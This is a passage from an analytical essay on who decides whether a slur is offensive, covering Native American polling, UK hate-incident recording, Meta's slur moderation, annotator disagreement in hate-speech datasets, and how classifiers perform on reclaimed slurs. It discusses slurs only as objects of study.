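The psychologists Stephanie Fryberg, Arianne Eason and colleagues recruited a larger sample online for *Unpacking the Mascot Debate* (2021) and released the results in early 2020. The Washington Times (2020) reports that 49% of respondents found the name offensive, some of them strongly. Another 38% said it did not bother them, and the remaining 13% took neither side. The University of Michigan's *Study shows much opposition to Native American mascots, names* reports that 67% of those who frequently took part in tribal or cultural practices found it offensive. The Native American news outlet ICT adds, in *Clear data natives are deeply insulted by Washington's NFL team*, that young people and citizens of federally recognised tribes also objected more.

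A majority rule would therefore give opposite answers depending on which of these respondents a researcher included. Just under half of all respondents objected, but a clear majority of those most involved in Native life did. If that group made up half the sample, only about 31% of the others objected. That would still meet the board's 30% standard for a substantial composite, so the choice of respondents would not matter under that standard.

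The definition of membership cannot explain the whole gap between the polls, however. In the *Post*'s poll, 90% of people enrolled in a tribe were not offended, the same share as in the full sample. The *Post* had people choose between "offensive" and "doesn't bother you" aloud to an interviewer they didn't know, while Fryberg and colleagues let people express degrees of agreement on a screen. Their volunteers from an online panel may also have held stronger views than the people the *Post* reached at random, although a random sample has its own bias if most of the people called do not answer.

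Answers varied with the wording of the question even within the 2016 poll. About seven in ten respondents did not think the word was disrespectful to Native Americans (The Washington Times, 2016), so up to three in ten did or were unsure, but only one in ten was offended by the team's name. Some people apparently saw the word as disrespectful but did not take the team's use of it personally.

The team dropped the name in July 2020, after sponsors threatened to withdraw. No law required the change by then, and polls still gave conflicting results.

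### One person's perception

The British police rule sets the lowest possible threshold. In 1993 a gang of white youths murdered Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, in London. William Macpherson, who led the public inquiry into the failed investigation, reported in 1999 that some officers had refused to accept that the murder was purely racist. He recommended that police treat any incident as racist if the victim or anyone else perceived it as racist, whether or not it was a crime. Police forces adopted this definition and later extended it to hostility over religion, sexual orientation, disability and transgender identity.

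The rule stopped officers from keeping a complaint out of the records because they doubted it. National guidance from 2014 told officers not to challenge a victim's perception directly and said that victims did not have to give evidence for it. The person who perceives an incident as racist does not have to belong to the targeted group. A white passer-by who overhears a slur can have the incident recorded as racist even if the Black person it was aimed at took it as a joke. Macpherson wanted to make sure that no complaint was lost, and he did not try to find out what a community thought.

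Police can reasonably use a much lower threshold for recording an incident than a court uses for punishing someone, because a record is not a finding of guilt. To convict someone of a racially aggravated offence, a court must be sure that the offender showed racial hostility towards the victim or was motivated by it, and the victim's perception is not enough to prove either.

Critics answered that a record can do harm by itself. In 2019 Humberside Police visited the workplace of Harry Miller, a former officer, after a reader complained about his tweets on transgender issues. The force agreed that he had committed no crime but recorded a "non-crime hate incident" against him. Such a record could show up in an enhanced background check requested by a future employer. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2021 that the national guidance interfered too much with freedom of expression. Police could still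 record incidents on the basis of perception, but the court required better safeguards.

The government responded with a code of practice in 2023. Officers could no longer record the name of the person complained about unless there was a real risk of significant harm or of a future crime, and they were told not to record trivial or malicious complaints. One person's perception could still start the process, but an officer now decided how far it went. Complaints that police were recording trivial incidents continued, and in 2024 *The Times* reported that a force had recorded an incident in which a nine-year-old called a classmate a "retard".

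In October 2025 the Metropolitan Police, which covers most of London, announced that it would stop investigating non-crime hate incidents but would keep recording them as intelligence. That December Nick Herbert, who chaired the national College of Policing, said that the category would be scrapped and replaced. When someone reports a crime, the police use a victim's belief that hatred was behind it for a different purpose, to guide what they look for.

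### Meta's lists and the Oversight Board

Meta bans posts that attack people with slurs, which it defines as words that inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation because of a characteristic such as race or sexual orientation. Its regional staff keep a separate list of slurs for each market, meaning a country or group of countries that share a language, and add words after studying how people use them locally. Meta does not poll the targeted group or require a particular number of its members to object. Once a word is on the list, a moderator or a classifier can remove a post that contains it, and users who repeatedly break the rule can lose access to some features or their whole account.

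There are exceptions for people who quote a slur to condemn or discuss it, and for those who use it about themselves or in an empowering way, as long as their intention is clear. Moderators therefore face the same problem as Dorn and colleagues' annotators, but often have to guess who wrote the post.

Users who think Meta has made a mistake can appeal to the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that the company set up and funds. Its members decide cases by majority vote and need not belong to the targeted group. Meta must carry out the Board's ruling on the individual post but can reject its wider recommendations.

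In 2022 the Board ruled on an Instagram account that described itself as a space for discussing queer life in Arab culture. The account had posted pictures of Arabic words used to insult effeminate or gay men, and the caption said the aim was to reclaim them. Meta removed the post, restored it when the user appealed, removed it again when someone else reported it, and restored it again after an internal review. The Board found that the exception plainly applied. It worried that moderators who could not recognise such a clear case would miss many others, and asked Meta to translate its internal guidance into Arabic and explain publicly how it compiles its lists. Arabic dialects differ, so a word that is an insult in Morocco may be harmless or unknown in Iraq, and a single list for Arabic speakers can easily be wrong.

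Membership of the group does not excuse every use of a slur. In 2021 the Board upheld the removal of a Facebook post about race and poverty in South Africa. The author, who appeared to be Black, had applied the k-word, the country's most notorious slur for Black people, to others he accused of currying favour with whites. The Board thought he was neither discussing the word nor using it in an empowering way.

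Meta loosened its rules in January 2025. It now lets users call gay or transgender people mentally ill, and it stopped scanning proactively for less serious violations. The ban on slurs and the exception for reclaimed uses stayed, but enforcement now depends more on user complaints. In April 2025, Meta's Oversight Board criticised the company for making the changes hastily and without publishing an assessment of their effect on human rights.

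Two of the Board's decisions later that year show different ways a list can fail. In one, Meta had removed a video in which a drag performer proudly used a listed slur about themselves. The word belonged on the list, but the moderators had missed the exception. The other concerned a comment on Kenyan politics containing "tugeges", which Meta had listed as a slur against the Kikuyu, the country's largest ethnic group. Moderators who applied the list correctly would have removed the comment, but the Board concluded that people used the word to mock blind loyalty to politicians and that it was not a slur against the Kikuyu as such.

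## What datasets do when annotators disagree

Most datasets store only one answer per item, so they don't preserve dissent the way the ruling on the football team's name preserves Bergsman's. When annotators disagree, the dataset's builder has to delete the item, choose an answer or store the labels in another form. The best choice depends on why the annotators disagreed.

### Causes of disagreement

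Suppose six LGBTQ+ people label ten posts from an LGBTQ+ forum as harmful or not harmful. Only two of the annotators, E and F, are transgender. Posts 5, 6 and 7 contain a slur for transgender people, and the rest contain the f-word.

| Post | Content | Who says "harmful" | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open insult | Everyone | 6 |
| 2 | Threat | Everyone | 6 |
| 3 | Greeting to friends | Nobody | 0 |
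| 4 | Memory of bullying at school | Nobody | 0 |
| 5, 6, 7 | Jokes about transgender people | E, F | 2 each |
| 8 | Invitation to a Pride party | C | 1 |
| 9 | One-line reply, shown alone | C, E, F | 3 |
| 10 | Quotation from a politician's speech | A, B, E, F | 4 |

On post 8, annotator C pressed the wrong key. On post 9, nobody could tell whether the writer was teasing a friend or attacking a stranger. On post 10, everyone had to guess because the instructions do not cover whether quoting a slur counts as harmful. All six annotators understood the jokes, but only E and F think they demean transgender people.

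A second look would correct the slip, a clearer rule would resolve the disagreement over the quotation, and seeing the rest of the conversation would probably resolve the one over the reply. None of these would change the labels on the jokes, because the annotators disagree about the jokes themselves.

The labels alone do not show why annotators disagree. C's vote on post 8 could have come from someone who objects to the f-word on party invitations. Asking annotators for their reasons is one way to find out. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe a dataset called VariErr, in which four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each answer. All four then judged whether each explanation was valid, including their own. In a review like this, C would take back the label on post 8, and E and F would defend theirs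 on the jokes.

Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, tried something similar with Reddit comments in six languages. They showed each comment in its thread, which deals with the problem of post 9, but kappa still averaged only 0.42 among the three annotators who judged whether each comment might be toxic. For 47 English comments, the annotators reviewed their disagreements about what the comment implied. Some disagreements came from mistakes, and others were between compatible answers. For example, one comment connected Turkey's 2023 earthquake with its president's religious policies, and annotators differed over whether its main point was the harm to Turkish Muslims or the president's conduct.

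Before the review, all three annotators had given identical answers on between 34% and 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After Schouten and colleagues corrected mistakes and accepted compatible answers, the figure was at least 72% for every question. The annotators regarded most of the remaining disagreements as reasonable differences of interpretation. But they had already agreed on whether these 47 comments were toxic, so the review does not explain disagreement about toxicity itself. We can also learn little from it about slurs, because the annotators did not answer the detailed questions for comments that were toxic only because they contained a slur or an insult.

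### Imposing a standard or asking for a view

Whether disagreement is a problem depends on what the dataset's builder asked annotators to do. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish prescriptive instructions, which tell annotators to apply one standard, from descriptive ones, which invite each annotator's own view. Dorn and colleagues' written definition of harm is prescriptive, while Chance and colleagues' request that annotators answer from lived experience is descriptive.

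To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues had 60 people label the same 200 tweets, in three groups of 20.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines increased agreement among the annotators, but a short definition did not, apparently because people fell back on their own views wherever it was open to interpretation. Dataset builders who supply only a sentence or two of definition may therefore think they have imposed a standard when they have collected annotators' opinions.

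Under prescriptive instructions, disagreement means that an annotator misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap. Disagreement under descriptive instructions is part of the result, though some of it may still come from mistakes. Röttger and colleagues advise dataset builders to choose one kind of instruction deliberately, and point out that taking a majority vote of descriptive labels defeats the purpose of collecting them.

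Prescriptive instructions also shift most of the decision from the annotators to whoever writes the guidelines. If the guidelines say that quoting a slur is harmless, all six annotators will label post 10 harmless, whatever they think of it. A builder who recruits members to apply outsiders' rules therefore gives them very little say. If members wrote the rules, careful outsiders could apply many of them. Röttger and colleagues warn that the chosen standard can leave out minority views if marginalised people take no part in choosing it.

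### Reducing six answers to one

The table shows what happens to the ten posts under four ways of producing a single label, and under a soft label.

| Treatment | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete disputed posts | Harmful | Not | Deleted | Deleted | Deleted | Deleted |
| Majority vote | Harmful | Not | Not | Not | Tie | Harmful |
| Discussion | Harmful | Not | Depends who gives way | Not | Depends on the thread | Depends on the rule |
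| Reliability weighting | Harmful | Not | Not | Not | Not | Harmful |
| Soft label | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Deleting every disputed post raises alpha from 0.39 to 1, but only because the difficult posts are gone. The builder also loses every example of the slur for transgender people. A classifier trained on the remaining four posts would learn nothing about that word, and a test built from them could not measure how a classifier handles it. Dorn and colleagues used a milder version of this approach, removing the 88 posts that had received opposite answers. Deletion makes most sense for a post like the ninth, if the rest of the conversation no longer exists and nobody can say what the writer meant.

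A majority vote discards the objections of E and F just as it discards C's slip. It also needs a rule for ties. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the builders of AfriHate, a collection of posts in African languages, resolved two-against-two ties in favour of "hate".

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out in *Dealing with Disagreements* that majority labels can contradict one another when different people label different posts. Suppose three of the six annotators, chosen at random, label each post. A joke then counts as harmful only if both E and F are on the panel, which happens 20% of the time. The three jokes would all receive the same label with probability 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52. In the other 48% of cases, a classifier would be trained to treat some of these jokes as harmful and others as not, although no annotator distinguished between them.

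### What discussion changes

If the six annotators discussed their labels, C would correct the slip and the group could agree on a rule for quotations. E and F might also persuade the others that the jokes are demeaning, or they might give in because they are outnumbered and tired of arguing. Either way, the dataset would record six matching labels.

In *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts*, Nkemelu, Shah and colleagues (2022) had eight native Burmese speakers label Facebook posts in pairs before Myanmar's 2020 election. On each of four days, the two people in a pair separately labelled the same 100 posts, then discussed their disagreements with each other and the project's trainer. Average agreement rose from 68.75% on the first batch to 93% on the fourth.

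The annotators also became much less likely to call a post hate speech, doing so in 286 of their 800 labels on the first batch, 48 on the second and 43 on the fourth. Given how often each annotator used the label, chance alone would produce about 59% agreement on the first batch and 90% on the fourth. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, therefore rose only from about 0.24 to 0.31, as a rough average over the pairs of annotators.

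Nkemelu and colleagues had shuffled the posts, so hateful ones are unlikely to have become so much rarer overnight. The first discussion probably changed the annotators' idea of what counts as hate speech. The rise in agreement does not show whether the discussion corrected a misunderstanding of the guidelines or led some annotators to drop sound objections.

The project recruited annotators for their knowledge of Myanmar's politics, not for their membership in the groups under attack, such as the Rohingya. If two outsiders miss the same insult, they won't disagree about it and so won't discuss it. Nkemelu and colleagues had the trainer confirm each pair's results to catch shared mistakes, but this check is limited by the trainer's own knowledge.

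In *Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025), six students had three rounds of training, then labelled about 11,500 texts as toxic or not, with an alpha of 0.56. The three students still on the project later checked these labels while marking which words made a text toxic. If they thought a label was wrong, all three relabelled the text and the majority decided.

A review like this can catch a slip such as C's, but it helps less when the reviewers lack the experience to see a problem. Atil and colleagues describe the students' backgrounds as Indian, Chinese and white, so outsiders probably labelled all the texts about Black people, the largest ethnic category in the dataset.

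### Why reliability weighting marks down a consistent minority

Some annotators are careless, and a dataset builder may want to give their votes less weight. Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) showed how to estimate people's error rates without knowing the correct answers. In outline, the method starts from provisional labels, such as the majority vote, and scores each annotator against them. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to annotators with better scores, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

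A simplified version gives each annotator a single accuracy, estimated from the nine of ten posts that have a majority label (post 9 is a tie). The calculation adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each person's record, so that nobody is treated as infallible after nine posts. An annotator's weight is their estimated chance of being right divided by their estimated chance of being wrong.

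| Annotator | Matches with the majority | Estimated accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 9 of 9 | 10/11 = 91% | 10 |
| D | 8 of 9 | 9/11 = 82% | 4.5 |
| C | 7 of 9 | 8/11 = 73% | 2.67 |
| E, F | 6 of 9 | 7/11 = 64% | 1.75 |

E and F now have the lowest scores, below C, the only person who pressed the wrong key. They lost their points by objecting to all three jokes.

The low scores also affect their votes on posts that have nothing to do with transgender people, such as post 9. C, E and F label it "harmful", with a combined weight of 2.67 × 1.75 × 1.75 = 8.2. A, B and D label it "not harmful", with a combined weight of 10 × 10 × 4.5 = 450. Starting from even odds, the method gives odds of about 55 to 1 that the post is harmless, although the annotators split three to three. In the next round, it counts this as another mistake by E and F, and their estimated accuracy falls to about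 58%.

The full method estimates separate error rates for harmful and harmless posts, but it gives the same result here. It estimates that E and F catch every harmful post but also label many harmless posts as harmful. With the same imaginary answers added, a "harmful" label from E multiplies the odds that a post is harmful by only 1.6, compared with 6.4 for one from A.

This happens because the method assumes that every post has one right answer and that annotators make their mistakes independently. Without outside evidence, it can score annotators only by how well they agree with others. If four of the six annotators were transgender and judged as E and F do, the other two would get the low scores. Collecting more posts does not help, because the method counts E and F as wrong on each new joke of this kind. The method is useful when disagreement comes from carelessness, but least suitable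 when a few annotators know something the rest do not.

### Storing the spread of answers

A soft label for one of the jokes records that a third of the annotators called it harmful. A builder can train a classifier to predict this share. If q is the share who said "harmful" and p is the classifier's prediction, a common measure of error is

loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the prediction p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), where q is the soft label. The derivative is zero when p = q, so training on a joke's soft label of 0.33 pushes the prediction towards 0.33, whereas training on the majority label pushes it towards zero.

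Soft labels keep errors as well as opinions. Because of C's slip, the label gives a party invitation a 17% chance of being harmful. Soft labels also don't record who objected. The label for the jokes would still be 0.33 if A and B had objected instead of the two transgender annotators. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes this criticism, arguing that someone designing a classifier needs to know who disagrees and why, not just how many people do.

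If a dataset stores each person's answers, a builder can calculate majority votes, weighted labels and soft labels from them, but cannot recover the individual answers from any of those labels. Storing the answers can reduce privacy, since a detailed description of an annotator from a small community may identify that person.

### Predicting each annotator

Davani and colleagues trained a classifier with a separate output to predict each annotator's label. All the outputs use a shared part of the classifier that processes the post. The shared part learns from every label, while each output learns only from its own annotator's labels.

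One program predicts how each of 18 people would label a post for hate speech, then takes the majority vote of those predictions. It was tested on 27,665 posts from the social media site Gab, each labelled by at least three of the 18, and its result for each post was compared with the majority vote of the people who had labelled it. The program's F1, a score out of 100 that rises as a classifier finds more hateful posts and flags fewer harmless ones, was 59.49, compared with 57.32 for a standard classifier trained on majority labels. The two classifiers disagreed on 1,945 posts. In 58% of those cases, the standard classifier had wrongly flagged a harmless post, often one containing a slur or the name of a social group.

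The gain in F1 was small, and results on a second dataset, about emotions, were mixed. The individual predictions were more useful for flagging likely disagreement. The real annotators tended to disagree more on posts where the predictions varied more, so a platform could send those posts to a human moderator.

Predicting each annotator's label does not protect a minority if the program then takes a majority vote. For a new joke like the fifth post, the program would predict "harmful" for E and F and "not harmful" for the other four, so the final label would still be "not harmful". Davani and colleagues used a majority vote in their tests but leave other builders free to combine the predictions differently.

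Gordon and colleagues let a classifier's builder choose whose predicted ratings count. They trained a model on 107,620 comments that 17,280 people had labelled. It predicts each person's rating from the comment, the person's earlier ratings and characteristics such as race and gender. The builder specifies a jury, for example six women and six men. The model randomly picks annotators who fit the description and averages their predicted ratings. It repeats this for many juries and reports the median of the averages.

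Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries this way. Non-white people's share of the jury seats was 2.9 times their share of a large existing toxicity dataset, and non-binary people's share was 31.5 times theirs. These differences in representation reversed 14% of the classifications.

For posts containing the slur for transgender people, a builder could reserve four of six jury seats for transgender annotators. If those jurors judged the jokes as E and F do, the verdict would be "harmful". Gordon and colleagues' software requires enough people from a group to fill its seats, so it would not form that jury with only E and F in the dataset. The moderator or engineer who picks the jury holds most of the power. If members' authority rests on self-determination, the targeted group should have a say in who serves on it.

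Fleisig, Abebe and Klein automated part of this choice in *When the Majority is Wrong*. Their system predicts which group a text targets, then estimates how annotators from that group would rate it. The estimate uses the annotators' demographics and their answers to questions such as whether toxic comments are a problem online.

On a five-point scale, the system predicted members' average rating with a mean error of 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the annotators. It was also 28% better at predicting how much members disagreed with each other. But these results depend on finding the right group, and the system identified exactly the right groups in only 58 of 100 texts checked. Transgender annotators, whose views matter most for the three jokes, were among those whose ratings it predicted worst, with errors above 1.24 points.

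### Recent results

Leonardelli and colleagues ran a competition in 2025 for systems that learn from disagreement. Fifteen teams predicted the spread of answers, the answers of individual annotators, or both. The four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. The previous competition, in 2023, included hate speech, but this one did not.

The winning team adapted a large language model to each dataset and showed it many of an annotator's earlier answers before it predicted the next one. Those examples greatly improved its predictions, but the annotator's demographic details made almost no difference. Orlikowski and colleagues also found that a person's past labels are more informative than the groups they belong to.

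Of the four subjects, irony is the closest to friendly uses of slurs, because both require the reader to see that the writer does not mean the words literally. The winner's estimate of the share of annotators who would call a reply ironic was off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with about 26 for predicting the most common spread of answers every time. In predicting individual annotators' labels, the winner was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common answer. No other team did significantly better than that guess. The test included only annotators whose earlier labels the systems had seen, so it does not measure how well they would predict the labels of new annotators.

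Belay and colleagues tried a compromise between modelling each annotator separately and merging them all. They measured how often each pair of annotators agreed, grouped those who tended to agree, and trained a program to predict each group's label. In the example, this method would group E and F because they gave the same answer to all ten posts.

Across hate speech datasets in 13 languages, the best version of the method had an average F1 of 73.9, compared with 61.2 for training on majority labels. But isiZulu, where the scores were 89.7 and 21.0, accounts for about two-fifths of the gap. All three isiZulu annotators agreed on 81% of the posts, so using majority labels cannot have lost enough information to explain the score of 21.0. The training run probably failed. The method also had nothing to group in isiZulu, because the same three people labelled every post. The difference is still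 substantial without isiZulu, with averages of 72.6 and 64.6.

Like Davani and colleagues, Belay and colleagues scored their programs by how well they reproduced the original majority vote. Their results suggest that keeping disagreement during training can help a program predict the majority vote, but they do not show that it serves the minority any better.

### Whether every view should count

Researchers who want to keep disagreement argue that a single label loses information. A post that divides a community differs from one that nobody minds, but a majority vote can record both as harmless. Davani and colleagues add that people with relevant experience may be rare among annotators, and a vote will then discard what they know. They cite a study of gang-related tweets in which annotators from the communities concerned drew on their own lives and labelled the tweets differently from graduate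 students.

Cercas Curry and colleagues think that whether a text is offensive depends on the person, but whether it is hate speech does not. They object to treating every annotator's answer as a valid perspective because this gives people who share a stereotype the same say as people who recognise it.

They describe several reasons why annotators may fail to label prejudice. Some stereotypes sound flattering, such as the claim that women need protection. Others come with a supposedly scientific explanation, such as the claim that evolution made women more nurturing. People are also reluctant to call a statement racist or sexist if they agree with it, because that would imply they are racist or sexist themselves. If 70% of annotators call such a statement harmless, the resulting soft label of 0.3 may measure how common the prejudice is.

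This objection is strongest against soft labels that do not record who gave which answer. It is weaker against jury learning, since a builder who records an opinion does not have to act on it. Cercas Curry and colleagues think it matters when a minority with the relevant experience disagrees with a majority that lacks it, and a builder can notice such a disagreement only by keeping individual answers. The two sides differ more over what to do next. Someone who treats hate speech as a matter of opinion may report the split as the result, whereas Cercas Curry and colleagues would look for annotators who are competent to answer.

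Recruiting only members keeps outsiders' prejudices out of the labels, but it does not settle the dispute. All six annotators in the example are LGBTQ+, but the slur in the jokes targets transgender people, and four of the six are not transgender. Cercas Curry and colleagues recommend letting annotators say when they lack the experience to label an item. If those four did so, the remaining two would agree, and the jokes would count as harmful. A researcher who wanted to preserve every perspective would keep all six answers and note which came from transgender annotators.

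Suppose that all six annotators are transgender and still split two to four. Cercas Curry and colleagues could say that the two are more easily offended, which a separate question about offence would reveal. But the two might insist that the jokes express contempt whether or not anyone is offended. Cercas Curry and colleagues concede that the boundaries of prejudice are fuzzy and that communities have to keep negotiating them. Reclaimed slurs often fall near these boundaries because members are still deciding how the word may be used. A single label would wrongly imply that the community had reached a decision.

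That argument does not extend to every post. If one of six members called the threat in post 2 harmless, a builder would have good reason to suspect a mistake or a misreading before recording the label as a minority perspective. Members can also absorb stereotypes about their own group. The women in *ModelCitizens* judged posts about women more leniently than outsiders did. They may have recognised harmless remarks that outsiders misjudged, or accepted some of the flattering stereotypes that Cercas Curry and colleagues describe. We can't tell these explanations apart, because the study did not collect separate ratings for offence and prejudice.

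## How classifiers perform against members' labels

Most classifiers tested against members' labels have done badly on reclaimed slurs, usually by flagging posts that members consider harmless. But their scores also depend on which posts researchers used and how they turned members' votes into labels.

### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose members consider 20 of 100 posts harmful, and a classifier flags 50 posts, including 15 of the harmful ones. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that are harmful, is 15/50 = 0.30. Its recall, the share of harmful posts that it flags, is 15/20 = 0.75. F1 combines the two:

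F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here, F1 is 0.43. The classifier also flagged 35 of the 80 harmless posts, so its false-positive rate is 44%.

F1 depends heavily on how common harmful posts are. A classifier that flagged every post would have an F1 of 0.33 if 20 of 100 posts were harmful, and 0.89 if 80 were.

### Five models on QueerReclaimLex

Dorn and colleagues tested two toxicity classifiers, Detoxify and Perspective API, and three language models, GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral. They gave the language models the same definition of harm that the annotators received. A second version of the prompt also stated whether the post's author belonged to the targeted group, and a third added four worked examples with explanations. In one example, a trans author recalls a customer who didn't want to pay for her coffee because a trans person was serving her. The explanation is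 that recounting such an incident is not harmful.

For posts attributed to members, precision ranged from 0.15 to 0.40. Even at 0.40, members considered six in ten of the flagged posts harmless. The table gives F1 scores for the language models and a rough F1 score for flagging every post, based on the shares that annotators labelled harmful (15.5% of posts attributed to members and 82.4% of those attributed to outsiders).

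| Supposed author | Prompt | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA 2 | Mistral | Flag every post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member | Post only | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Member | Author stated | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Member | Author and examples | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Outsider | Post only | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| Outsider | Author stated | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| Outsider | Author and examples | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

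Stating who wrote the post helped GPT-3.5 with posts by both members and outsiders, but helped LLaMA 2 only with outsiders' posts. The worked examples helped more with members' posts. They raised LLaMA 2's precision from 0.19 to 0.40, although its recall fell from 0.90 to 0.78. Mistral began flagging too few members' posts and caught only 28% of the harmful posts.

The models scored much better on outsiders' posts, mostly because the annotators considered so many of those posts harmful. Flagging every one of them would have scored higher than any of the models did.

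The models' scores also depended more on which slur a post contained than the annotators' labels did. The choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each language model's scores when the prompt contained only the post, compared with at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' labels. The models' percentages fell as Dorn and colleagues added worked examples and information about the post's author to the prompt.

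These tests probably overstate how often the classifiers would flag ordinary posts by LGBTQ+ people. Dorn and colleagues chose tweets that Detoxify had rated highly toxic, so Detoxify was bound to do badly. This selection probably made Perspective do worse too, because both programs were trained on data collected by Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective.

Both annotators agreed that the text of 464 posts showed the writer was a member. F1 on these posts never exceeded 0.24, which Dorn and colleagues take as a sign that the models did not use these clues. But very few of these posts were harmful, apparently only 15, since every recall figure for them is a multiple of one-fifteenth. A classifier that caught all 15 and wrongly flagged a tenth of the others would have an F1 of only about 0.40.

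The false-positive rate is more informative here. GPT-3.5 caught 14 of the 15 harmful posts when given only the text, but its precision was 0.05, so it also flagged between 240 and 300 of the 449 harmless ones. That is more than half, even though the writers had shown that they belonged to the group.

These results are now history, since all three language models date from 2023 or earlier and much stronger ones have replaced them.

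### Newer models

Chance and Chang tested eight newer systems on the 300 posts that Chance and colleagues had collected. Four were general-purpose language models, including GPT-4o, and four were built for moderation, including OpenAI's moderation model and Meta's Llama Guard 3. None reliably agreed with members, and all did worst on language that Black communities had reclaimed. The moderation systems were not consistently better than the general-purpose models.

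Chance and Chang also added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, which changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. If a platform writes a better definition of reclamation into its policy, the model's explanations may therefore become more convincing while its mistakes stay the same.

Some of the disagreement between classifiers and members comes from the test itself. Llama Guard 3 labels a text safe or unsafe and assigns it a hazard category, but does not classify the slur itself. The moderation system WildGuard was designed mainly to judge requests to chatbots. Chance and Chang counted Llama Guard 3's "unsafe" and WildGuard's "harmful request" as "derogatory", although a post can be unsafe for reasons unrelated to the slur. They also merged members' answers in a way that penalises a system for recognising a harmless quotation.

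*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four newer models in September 2026, including DeepSeek Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. It used HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test cases, many of which repeat the same sentence about different groups. Each model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases, was at least 0.95.

The models appeared to wrongly flag harmless cases more often for some groups than for others. These gaps largely disappeared when Wang and Song compared identical sentences about each group. They traced the gaps to reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some of the groups. So despite their high overall scores, the models mistook some reclaimed uses for hate speech. HateCheck's cases are also designed to have clear answers, so the scores do not show how the models would handle posts that members disagree about.

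Neither study included the strongest models available in late 2026, which might do considerably better.

### Perspective's scores and members' votes

Chance and colleagues compared Perspective with members without first creating a gold label. For each post, they took the share of annotators who would want it reported and Perspective's "identity attack" score, which runs from 0 to 1. They then averaged the absolute difference between the two:

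average gap = average of |share who would report − Perspective's score|

| Supposed author | n-word | f-word | b-word | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Outsider | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Perspective scored some posts too high and others too low. "Smoking 20 [f-word]s at once is insanity" is about cigarettes, but Perspective scored it 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would report it if a member had written it. It scored the post that tells somebody to shut up and calls them the f-word 0.90 lower than the share who would report it if an outsider had written it.

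Chance and colleagues conclude that Perspective is better calibrated to posts by outsiders. That is true for the n-word, but calibration was almost the same for outsiders' and members' posts containing the f-word, and for the b-word the scores were closer to members' judgements of posts by other members. Perspective scored every post containing the n-word at 0.40 or higher, whereas only 24% of annotators' answers favoured reporting such posts when a member had written them.

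Black annotators were split nearly evenly on most of the 100 posts in which outsiders used the n-word. A program that gave every post a score of 0.5 would therefore have had an average gap of at most about 0.17. Perspective's gap of 0.14 on these posts does not show that it could identify the ones Black annotators objected to.

A share based on six people is also only a rough estimate of what a community thinks. If exactly half of a community would report a post, the share in a random panel of six will differ from one half by about 0.16 on average. A program that correctly predicted the community's true share for every such post would therefore still have an average gap of about 0.16. The gap of 0.42 is too large to explain this way, but the difference between, say, 0.18 and 0.22 could easily be chance.

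The two numbers also measure different things. Perspective estimates how likely readers are to see a comment as an attack on someone's identity, while the annotators said whether they wanted a moderation model to report it. Someone could see a post as an attack and still not want it reported.

Perspective's last day is 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which offers users no direct help in moving to another service. After that, nobody will be able to check how Perspective scores new posts. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) discuss what researchers should learn from losing a tool that many used for measurement.

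### One classifier, two error rates

Most tests need a yes-or-no label for each post, and changing the threshold for that label can change a classifier's measured error rate even if the classifier stays the same. For example, if six members label 100 posts and a classifier flags 47 of them, the number of flags counted as errors can depend on how many members must call a post derogatory for it to be labeled that way.

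| Members who say "harmful" | Posts | Flagged by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 3 |
| 1 | 20 | 6 |
| 2 or 3 | 20 | 12 |
| 4 or 5 | 20 | 16 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 |

If one vote is enough to count a post as harmful, only the 30 posts in the first row are harmless. The classifier flagged three of them, so its false-positive rate is 10%. If it takes four votes to count a post as harmful, the 70 posts in the first three rows are harmless. The classifier flagged 21 of them, so its false-positive rate is 30%.

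Moving the threshold from one vote to four also lowers precision from 44/47 = 0.94 to 26/47 = 0.55 and raises recall from 44/70 = 0.63 to 26/30 = 0.87. A company could choose the one-vote threshold to show that its classifier rarely silences anyone, while its critics could choose the four-vote threshold to argue that it often does.

### Training on members' labels

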